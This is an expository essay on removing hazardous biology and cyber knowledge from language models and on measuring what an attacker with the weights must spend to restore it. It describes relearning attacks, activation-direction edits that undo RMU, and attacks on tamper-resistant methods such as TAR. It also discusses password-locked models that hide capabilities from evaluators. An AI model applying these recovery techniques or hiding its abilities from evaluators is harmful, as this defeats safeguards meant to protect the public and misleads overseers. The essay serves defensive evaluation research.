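# Attacker recovery cost as a test for funding knowledge removal in language models

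## Knowledge removal and the attacker who holds the weights

Knowledge removal is the attempt to make a language model lack specific knowledge while leaving its other abilities intact. It grew out of privacy law, but much recent work concerns hazardous knowledge, such as facts and laboratory methods that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A model without that knowledge should be of little use for those purposes, even to someone who has bypassed every other safeguard.

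A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model over a vast body of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model acquires most of what it can recall about virology or network security at this stage, because the text includes papers, textbooks and forum posts on those subjects. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to train research models with 6.9 billion weights, which they did not intend to compete with the best models of that size.

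Fine-tuning is the same procedure with a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Each adjustment of the weights is one step, and researchers often use the number of steps as a rough measure of the amount of fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge remains in the weights, though, so a user who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal) still gets the answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* for removing the knowledge because a jailbroken model cannot provide what it does not have.

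### An attacker with the file

Recovery cost is the least an attacker must spend to bring removed knowledge back. It concerns attackers who have the model's weights, either because the developer published them or because the attacker stole them. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can screen prompts, close accounts and patch the model when a new jailbreak turns up. An attacker with the weights can run the model on hardware that nobody else watches, try as often as the budget allows, and change any weight. O'Brien and colleagues call this freedom to modify the model the defining challenge of open-weight safety.

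Developers cannot recall copies of a model's weights once they have released them. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their guardrails deliberately removed, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability.

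The obvious way for the attacker to recover the knowledge is a relearning attack, which means fine-tuning the model on texts about the removed subject and periodically checking whether it can answer questions on that subject again. We assume the attacker has no copy of the model from before the removal, since that copy would still have the knowledge.

### Removing records and removing abilities

The word "unlearning" covers two aims, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. The older aim comes from privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a company that has already trained on someone's records needs a way to undo that. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose to call this "untraining". Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the records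 to delete, and $A(D)$ the model that a training procedure $A$ yields from $D$. Perfect untraining turns $A(D)$ into something that nobody could tell apart from $A(D \setminus S)$, the model retrained from the start without those records. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between probability distributions over weights. In the standard definition, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

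$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta,$$

where $U$ is the treated model, and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the closer the match.

Untraining need not make the model worse at anything. Suppose $S$ consists of three virology papers out of ten thousand. A model retrained without those three would still learn virology from the others, so a perfectly untrained model still knows virology. If the original model never memorised the three papers, untraining should leave it unchanged.

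That outcome would be a failure for safety. Triantafillou and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for the case where $S$ is only a sample of a larger set $S^{\text{full}}$, which contains everything in the training data that carries the unwanted concept or behaviour. The target is $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, a model that never saw any of it. Unlearning in this sense has to generalise from some examples of dangerous virology to all of it, including passages nobody listed. It also needs different tests from those used for privacy. A privacy researcher may check whether an outsider can infer that a given record was in the training set, but a model could pass that check on every listed paper and still explain the methods in them.

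This target is a model never trained on the dangerous material, and it is the natural yardstick for recovery cost. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call it the oracle in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. It is hard to define precisely because nobody can list every document that teaches a dangerous technique. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that their definition works only where removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge it kept. They regard privacy, where the records to remove can be identified, as the most viable use of unlearning.

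### How the main methods work

Unlearning methods start from two collections of examples, a forget set showing what the model should no longer know and a retain set showing what it should still know. In safety work, these are curated samples that need not come from the training data. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the research papers behind their test questions, and their cybersecurity forget set from a filtered crawl of the code-sharing site GitHub. For the retain set, ordinary Wikipedia articles worked better than general biology papers, which were so close to the forget set that training on them risked restoring the removed knowledge.

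Gradient difference works on the model's outputs. Training normally lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the text that actually follows. Gradient difference lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. It is simple and rather crude. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark that tests unlearning on invented facts, includes it among baselines that it describes as weak. Making one wording of a fact improbable can also shift probability to a paraphrase of the same fact, a result that Triantafillou and colleagues cite for closely related methods.

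RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues introduced, and it works inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU picks one layer and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ once. It then fine-tunes the model so that activations on forget-set text move towards a point far out along $\mathbf{u}$, while activations on retain-set text stay where they were:

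$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2$$

Here $M(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at the chosen layer, $c$ sets the magnitude of the target, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. Only the weights of that layer and the two before it change. The later layers then receive activations too large for them to process usefully. The size of the activations seems to matter more than their direction. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations towards those of a novice, but further tests showed that the gain came from the larger activations and that a random direction did just as well.

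On Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions of the WMDP benchmark from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But on MMLU's virology questions, which cover introductory material that a developer would want to keep, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

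Circuit breaking also acts on activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, developed it to stop harmful outputs of any kind, and other researchers have since used it to suppress knowledge. It has no fixed target like $\mathbf{u}$. For each harmful text, it compares the activations $h_{\text{old}}$ of the original model with the activations $h_{\text{new}}$ of the treated one, and minimises

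$$\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so this term stops changing the model once the vectors reach a right angle. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. Across a set of attacks, the average rate at which Mistral-7B complied with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Those drops are large, but the attacks manipulate prompts or activations, and none retrains the model, which is the first thing an attacker with the weights would try.

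Data filtering acts before the model has learned anything. O'Brien and colleagues took a list of key terms from the WMDP biology forget set and flagged every pretraining document that contained two or more of them. More than 91% of the documents passed, and the flagged ones were removed during the main phase of pretraining. In one variant, a small classifier screened the flagged documents in the final phase, and the harmless ones were restored. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Lee and colleagues, among others, doubt that precise filtering is practical at the necessary scale. This result is some evidence that it is, though it covers one subject and fairly small models. A developer has to choose filtering before pretraining, so one who already has a trained model must start again. A filtered model can also still use hazardous text that someone puts into its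 prompt.

### What WMDP measures

The usual test of whether knowledge removal has worked is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants in those fields wrote them, at a cost of more than 200,000 dollars. They removed questions they judged sensitive and kept those about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous kind. For example, one biology question is about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is useful in gene therapy but doesn't explain how to make a weapon.

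It is hard to check publicly whether such a proxy tracks the knowledge it stands in for. Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to release, and it scored about the same on them as on the public set, both before and after RMU. This is the right kind of check, though it covers only one model and one method.

A low score is more informative than a high one. They interpret a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks knowledge a weapon-maker would need, while a model that answers well may still be unable to turn the facts into a working plan. The questions test factual knowledge but not tool use or the ability to complete a long task.

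The multiple-choice format also makes some answers easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology part. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, and relied on the remaining 868 and on a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. So a recovery cost measured on WMDP applies to getting these answers back, and a person trying to build a weapon may need much more than these answers.

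### What a funder has to decide

Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, whose owner can always apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model, so their threat model excluded later fine-tuning. When they nonetheless fine-tuned an RMU-treated Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance on the cybersecurity questions came back. Methods designed to withstand tampering have done little better. O'Brien and colleagues report that, in earlier work, fine-tuning could consistently undo them within several hundred steps or fewer. Results like these explain the pessimism of Lee and colleagues, who say that current methods suppress knowledge instead of removing it and that a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back.

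No method, including data filtering, can permanently keep knowledge out of a model whose weights an attacker holds. With enough text and computing time, the attacker can teach virology to a model that never saw it, much as pretraining taught it to the original model. Methods differ in how much the attacker needs to restore the knowledge, so a funder has to say how much text, computation or money that must take before the research merits support.

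## Testing whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

An attacker can usually restore knowledge easily if it is still in the weights, and a low test score does not show that it has been removed. To answer a question, a model has to retrieve the fact from its weights and then carry it through the later layers to the output. A treatment that breaks only the second step can make the model fail every question. RMU may well work this way, since it changes only three layers.

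Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found direct evidence that knowledge was only hidden in an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B. They worked out the average direction in which RMU had shifted the model's activations at each layer, and removed that direction while the model ran. Without changing any weights, this raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the untreated model's 64.4%. One direction per layer is far too little to hold the answers to 1,273 questions, so the answers must already have been in the weights. In another experiment, they brought accuracy back to 54.0% by deleting the 0.9% of weights most responsible for the drop, which cannot have added knowledge.

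Researchers can also train a model to hide an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An examiner without the password would measure only the weaker performance.

Whether hidden knowledge shows up can also depend on how the examiner asks. According to *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a treated model can suppress answers to particular forms of question while keeping the knowledge, and every method looked worse under a broader set of questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formalizes the problem. The part of the model that turns internal representations into words can make the output almost uninformative about a fact without changing the information in the representations.

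### The held-out facts test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of absence. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, a model that has really lost the fact would have the same weights as it has now, apart from the chance variation in training. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The information is gone if and only if

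$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model. Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning attack in which the attacker already has some of the facts:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that someone who learned all but one of them still could not guess the last.
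2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the treated model on a random four fifths of the facts, called $T$.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, called $V$.

Fine-tuning on $T$ cannot teach the answers in $V$, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold answers, because the unlearning treated both sets alike. If accuracy on $V$ then rises well above chance, the answers must have already been in the weights.

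When facts are independent, a model that recovers them after fine-tuning on related text must have kept them. For example, if fine-tuning on other dates lets a model give the right date, the model still contained that date, because the other dates don't reveal it. The test could be too strict if a little related text let the model work out knowledge that had really been removed, but independent facts rule this out.

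Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions. Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened. WMDP-Deduped is a version of WMDP without the questions that test skills or repeat information. For MMLU, they grouped the subjects into ten categories with little in common and unlearned five of them. Random Birthdays pairs made-up names with random birth years, which they had to teach the model first. They divided the questions into fifths of 157, and the attacker trained on four of the fifths, or 628 questions. They unlearned the facts from plain text and used multiple-choice questions only for retraining and testing, since a method should remove a fact and not just one way of asking about it.

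They ran most of the experiments on Llama 3 8B, with gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on random wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. All three lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, though the wrong-answer method lowered it least. Retraining then brought that accuracy close to its original level on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped. In every case, accuracy on $V$ was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

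That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing already earns 25%. If the original model scored 65%, guessing alone would give 38% of that accuracy, and recovering 88% of it would mean that about four fifths of the accuracy above guessing had returned. Stronger unlearning did not help much either. On Years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, and accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

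On Random Birthdays, RMU's share was again high, but the shares for gradient difference and the wrong-answer method stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same retraining, so these two methods seem to have removed nearly all of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining. They used only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason to distrust results on benchmarks such as TOFU, whose invented facts a model also has to learn by fine-tuning.

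To check that the test catches hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that they knew contained some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, undoing the damage for $T$ might not undo it for $V$. A high score after retraining is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge is still there, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is gone. The test also needs independent facts, and a skill such as programming is hard to divide into them.

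### Newer methods on the same test

The 88% figure describes methods available in 2024, and some later ones do much better. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) ran the test on six methods and two models. On WMDP-Deduped, retraining raised an RMU-treated Llama model from 29.9% to 64.9%, almost exactly its score before unlearning. The paper's own method puts the layers richest in forget-set knowledge back into the untreated model and unlearns them there, so that changes in other layers cannot mask what remains. With this method, the Llama model scored 38.8% after retraining. The result was weaker on Zephyr-7B, which scored 42.7% after retraining, against 59.2% for the original model.

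The largest improvement comes from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives accuracy on $V$ for Llama-3.1-8B before and after retraining on $T$.

| Questions | Original model | RMU | Best new combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
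| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The biology score after retraining is about what guessing would give. The new combination also did less damage than RMU. It kept MMLU accuracy at 63.8% or above, compared with 65.1% in the original model, while RMU lowered it to below 57% on all three datasets.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of a model's activations. These vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the rest. Older methods mostly change the model along the shared directions, and fine-tuning on similar text soon changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the fraction of the change along direction $k$ that an attacker undoes in $n$ steps is roughly

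$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. The new method concentrates the unlearning on directions with low variance, where the same attack makes slow progress.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) also steers unlearning away from the shared directions. The researchers too keep the attacker's facts separate from the test facts, and they avoid benchmarks with inserted facts because of what Deeb and Roger found. They measured how far the probability of the right answer remained below the original model's after an attack. This drop was 4 to 40 times as large with their method as with the best of five older methods. Such multiples are easy to reach when the older methods leave almost no drop, so the accuracies in the table are easier to interpret. In all three papers, the researchers who designed the method also chose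 the attacks, and an outside team might recover more of the knowledge.

### Recovery from text without the answers

The held-out facts test gives the attacker material of the same kind as the forgotten facts. In other experiments the attacker had much less, and the knowledge often came back anyway.

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their treated models on ten examples from the retain set, which contains none of the hazardous material. Accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 29.9% to 61.6% for the RMU model, and from 29.5% to 52.7% for the model treated with negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to treat forget-set answers as undesirable. A thousand such examples fully restored the knowledge in both. For comparison, ten examples raised the accuracy of a model that had only learned to refuse these questions through ordinary safety training from 27.9% to 57.0%. By this measure, RMU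 was no harder to undo than refusal training. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar pattern across five methods. Its models scored 0% on the forget set, and most regained some of the target knowledge after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from a general instruction dataset.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether fine-tuning on loosely related text could bring back unlearned knowledge. They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts from Zephyr-7B by gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain set. They then fine-tuned the model on paragraphs of general knowledge from public articles, after checking that these did not directly answer any test question. Another language model rated the answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after fine-tuning. Such ratings are weaker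 evidence than accuracy against an answer key. The result also depended on the unlearning method. An RMU-treated model began to answer multiple-choice questions again, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences about the unlearned material.

They used a toy experiment to study how fine-tuning on a text can restore an answer that the text does not contain. They trained a model to memorise lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced that pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on extracts that stopped at "Anthony". The longest fine-tuning restored the full pair in every trial when it had occurred seven times in the lists, in 23% of trials when it had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once. The unlearning had made each name improbable without breaking the link between them.

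Neither Łucki nor Hu compared their treated models with a model never trained on the removed material, so a sceptic could say that fine-tuning taught the models the knowledge again instead of uncovering it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes and then unlearned 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, close to the score of a model retrained without them. They then fine-tuned both models on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. With several unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, so fine-tuning alone had not taught it to classify them.

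This is the clearest demonstration of hiding, though it concerns individual pictures rather than a body of knowledge. The choice of untypical pictures matters because a model classifies typical ones correctly even if it never saw them. The methods that resisted recovery tended to have moved the weights further from the original model. When Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately moved the weights further away, resistance improved more, but the models became less accurate on new pictures.

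Researchers disagree about what the fine-tuning text has to share with the forgotten material. In the toy experiment, Hu and colleagues found that women's names brought the pair back in 20% of trials, compared with 9% for gibberish, which suggests that related content helps. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that shared syntax matters more than a shared topic. They had a model unlearn the full names of invented authors from TOFU and prepared two sets of questions for fine-tuning. One set asked other things about the same authors, and the other asked for different authors' full names in nearly the same words. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, however long the fine-tuning lasted, while the similarly worded questions restored names within a few steps.

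Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrases around an answer, and the name itself much less. Once fine-tuning restores the phrase, the model produces the name again. When they paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the same attack no longer recovered the names. They also repeated an earlier comparison with equal amounts of fine-tuning, and found that Latin filler text revived Harry Potter trivia about as well as descriptions of the characters did.

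This account fits the held-out facts test, where the retraining questions have the same format as the test questions. It doesn't weaken the test, because a question format contains no dates. But TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove, so paraphrasing may work less well on facts learned in pretraining.

Surviving fine-tuning on harmless text is not enough to show that a model is safe. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can look robust when the attacker has only retained material, yet return most of the forgotten content when the attacker also has forget-set examples. Weak attacks can also make a model look robust. Three of the five training set-ups compared in the paper restored nothing or ruined the model, so surviving them does not show that the knowledge is gone. But recovery from forget-set examples is harder to interpret,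 since those examples may be teaching the content again.

### Absence and cost

Testing whether knowledge is absent is different from testing how hard it is to restore, and a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Random Birthdays shows that knowledge a model lacks can be easy to add. A model that had never seen the made-up birthdays would have no trace of them in its weights and would pass the held-out facts test. But anyone with the list could teach it the birthdays by fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger did with their models before trying to remove the knowledge.

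The opposite case would arise if a developer encrypted a virology manual and stored it in a model's weights, so that the model could use it only when the prompt contained a long random key. An attacker without the key would have to teach the model virology as if it had never learned any. Recovery would take a lot of training, even though the weights still contained the whole manual.

The attacker cares only about recovery cost, and Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require the information to be absent. They test for absence because resistance is easy to overestimate. A measured recovery cost covers only the attacks that somebody has tried, and the next one may need far less effort, as happened with RMU when an edit to the activations restored the answers without any training. If the information is absent, no attack can extract it from the weights, and the attacker has to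 bring it from outside. That may take little effort, but better ways of searching the weights will not reduce it.

The number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to recover is weak evidence on its own that the knowledge was gone. A model that answers virology questions again after 200 steps may have remembered the answers or learned them from the fine-tuning. Some methods also slow fine-tuning down without removing anything. The step count is therefore more informative when compared with that of a model that was never trained on the virology material and is given the same fine-tuning.

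When a model fails the held-out facts test, the result puts an upper limit on the recovery cost. If six passes over 628 questions bring back most of the other answers, recovering those answers takes no more than that training. This is one reason for a funder to adopt the test as an early check.

### Knowledge behind a password

Fabien Roger has pointed out that the held-out facts test works only because fine-tuning readily exposes what a model hides. If someone found a way to make a model very hard to fine-tune on a chosen subject, a developer could train the model to fail hazardous questions unless the prompt contained a password. People with the password could access all the knowledge, while anyone else could fine-tune on $T$, see no recovery on $V$ and conclude that the knowledge was gone. Roger would also distrust the same method without a password, since failing to extract the knowledge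 would no longer be good evidence that it was absent.

So far, fine-tuning has opened these locks fairly easily. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, and a few hundred examples did so on MMLU. Fine-tuning on one locked ability could also unlock others, even some with different passwords. The held-out facts test relies on the same kind of spread from $T$ to $V$. These locks were not built to withstand fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger attacked RepNoise, a method designed to withstand it, and recovered the accuracy after trying a wide range of fine-tuning settings. Roger thinks strong resistance is hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources, and considers the test usable for that reason.

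The 2026 results make this less certain. Xiao and colleagues' model scores 26.4% on biology after retraining, but the information may be gone or this kind of fine-tuning may not reach it. Their formula allows for hidden knowledge, because it implies that changes along low-variance directions wear off slowly, not that they are permanent. They also argue that an attacker's updates along those directions largely cancel out, so even unlimited steps would not reliably rebuild the original information. Sondej and colleagues offer some further evidence for their own method, since an attacker who knew how it worked did no better than one using ordinary fine-tuning.

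Nobody has suggested that either group's models contain a password. But a low score on $V$ cannot rule out hidden knowledge, and a stronger attack could settle the question only if it succeeded. Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden may hardly matter for an outsider without a password, because recovery is difficult either way. It matters a great deal if someone on the developer's staff has the password, or if a thief steals it with the weights.

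## How recovery cost is measured

To measure recovery cost, a researcher has to decide how much knowledge counts as recovered, which attacks to try, and how to count what each attack spends. Let $t$ be the target level, for example 60% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Let $A$ be the set of attacks, and let $s_a(b)$ be the model's score after attack $a$ has spent a budget of $b$. Then the recovery cost is

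$$C(t) = \min\{\, b : s_a(b) \ge t \ \text{for some}\ a \in A \,\},$$

the smallest budget at which at least one of the attacks reaches the target. Two fine-tuning runs with different texts or settings count as different attacks, so $A$ may be large even when it contains nothing but relearning attacks.

A published recovery cost means little without the list of attacks used to measure it, because a real attacker can go beyond that list and the result may depend heavily on what it contains. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rewrite a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary fine-tuning becomes very slow. The paper also proves that an attacker who knows enough about such methods can restore fast training, at a cost that grows only in proportion to the model's size. $C(t)$ is therefore high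 if $A$ contains only ordinary fine-tuning, but drops when $A$ includes this attack, even though the model is the same.

### The recovery curve and the learning rate

For each budget, a researcher can plot the highest score that any attack in $A$ reaches within it. The curve starts at the treated model's score and rises as the budget grows, and $C(t)$ is the budget at which it first reaches $t$. The whole curve is more useful than one point on it, because a model might regain half of its lost accuracy on a very small budget and need a much larger one to regain the rest.

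The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, is usually the setting that matters most. If it is too low, the model hardly changes within the budget, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable and can ruin the model. Rosati and colleagues attacked treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps, with the final accuracy on WMDP biology in brackets. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the safeguard will withstand them later.

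| Method | Before the attack | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 70 (61.6%) | 50 (62.4%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |

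How quickly an attacker can undo TAR depends heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, the model still scores 30.7% after 510 steps, not far above guessing. At a rate ten times as high, the same model passes 60% in about 66 steps. Testing only the lowest rate would make TAR look very successful, but that result would mostly reflect the choice of learning rate.

The best learning rate can also change with the number of training steps. A high rate recovers knowledge quickly but may damage the model, and a lower rate may recover more over a longer run. Lee and colleagues therefore ran their relearning attacks at several learning rates and took the worst result for the defender at each step count. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which ranks unlearning methods for image classifiers by a related measure of how long relearning takes, instead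 recommends a learning rate that balances sensitivity against computing time. That is reasonable for ranking methods, but an attacker would use whichever rate works fastest.

Averages over repeated runs can also make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can repeat the attack a few times and keep the best result. At the second-lowest rate, the attack on the gradient-difference model took 223 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 248, so some runs must have finished much sooner than the average. O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks on each of their models and plotted the mean, which makes the models look a little safer than the best of the four attacks would.

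$C(t)$ counts only the successful run, not the search for good settings. If an attacker needed forty trials to find the right learning rate, the total cost could be forty times as high. But once someone publishes the setting, the next attacker can skip the search, so leaving it out is the cautious choice for a defender.

### Steps, tokens and operations

Researchers report budgets in several units, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list this among the reasons why results are hard to compare. The most common unit, the step, is also the least informative. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the size of the batch is up to whoever runs the training:

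$$\text{tokens} = \text{steps} \times \text{examples per batch} \times \text{tokens per example}.$$

In O'Brien and colleagues' attack, each batch contained 16 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 32,768 tokens in total. When they pretrained the same models, each batch contained about 4.2 million tokens, 128 times as many. Their longest attack took up to 10,000 steps, but its 305 million tokens would have filled only about 73 steps of pretraining.

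Counting steps instead of examples can even reverse which of two attacks looks larger. According to the largest figures that O'Brien and colleagues compiled from earlier papers, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 3,000 steps on one example at a time, and so went through at most 3,000 examples. TAR's developers stopped at 500 steps, but with batches of up to 128 examples they may have gone through as many as 64,000.

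Counting examples is better, but examples vary in length, from a short quiz question to a long passage from a scientific paper. Counting tokens avoids that problem. It still matters whether the count includes repeats, because an attacker has to pay for computation on every pass but has to find the text only once. O'Brien and colleagues' attack went through its texts twice, so its 305 million tokens include only about half that many tokens of distinct text.

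To compare models of different sizes, researchers convert tokens into arithmetic operations. For a model with $P$ weights that trains on $N$ tokens, the usual approximation is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6\,P\,N.$$

Fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four. Fine-tuning a model with 6.86 billion weights on 305 million tokens therefore needs about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. This rule is approximate, and O'Brien and colleagues measured a factor of 8.32 instead of 6 in their pretraining runs, mainly because they saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice.

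Experiments can measure recovery cost more consistently in tokens and operations than in money, because the monetary cost depends on hardware prices, wages and how hard the text is to find. A funder would probably still prefer a figure in money.

### What to compare the cost with

The recovery ratio compares the treated model with a never-trained model under the same attacks and at the same target:

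$$R(t) = \frac{C_{\text{treated}}(t)}{C_{\text{never}}(t)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the treated model gives the attacker no head start. At 0.1, the attacker needs a tenth of what it would take to teach the never-trained model. The ratio can exceed 1 if a method also makes fine-tuning slower, as Rosati and colleagues' does. The attack must use each model's own best learning rate, since a rate that suits one model better than the other would distort the ratio.

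There are also two ways to compare recovery with learning from scratch, and they give very different numbers. The whole-model ratio divides the recovery cost by the cost of training a comparable model from random weights on everything, including grammar, history and cooking. The domain ratio divides the tokens used in the attack by the tokens about the hazardous subject that an ordinary model reads during pretraining:

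$$W(t) = \frac{C_{\text{treated}}(t)}{C_{\text{whole model}}}, \qquad D(t) = \frac{\text{tokens in the attack}}{\text{domain tokens in pretraining}}.$$

The denominator of the domain ratio is hard to determine because it depends on where the subject ends. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between 0.94% and 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining, depending on how strict the filters were. If those documents were of average length, the domain text was between 5 and 42 billion of that phase's 500 billion tokens. An attack of 305 million tokens would then equal between 0.7% and 6.5% of the domain text, but less than 0.06% of all the text the model was trained on.

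Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has 10 billion weights, and its developer pretrained it on 1 trillion tokens, of which 10 billion were about virology. The developer then applied an unlearning method. The target is 60% accuracy on a virology test.

| Invented example | Treated model | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed to reach 60% | 20 million | 200 million |
| Operations | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ |
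| Share of the cost of training a whole model | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| Share of the virology text in pretraining | 0.2% | 2% |

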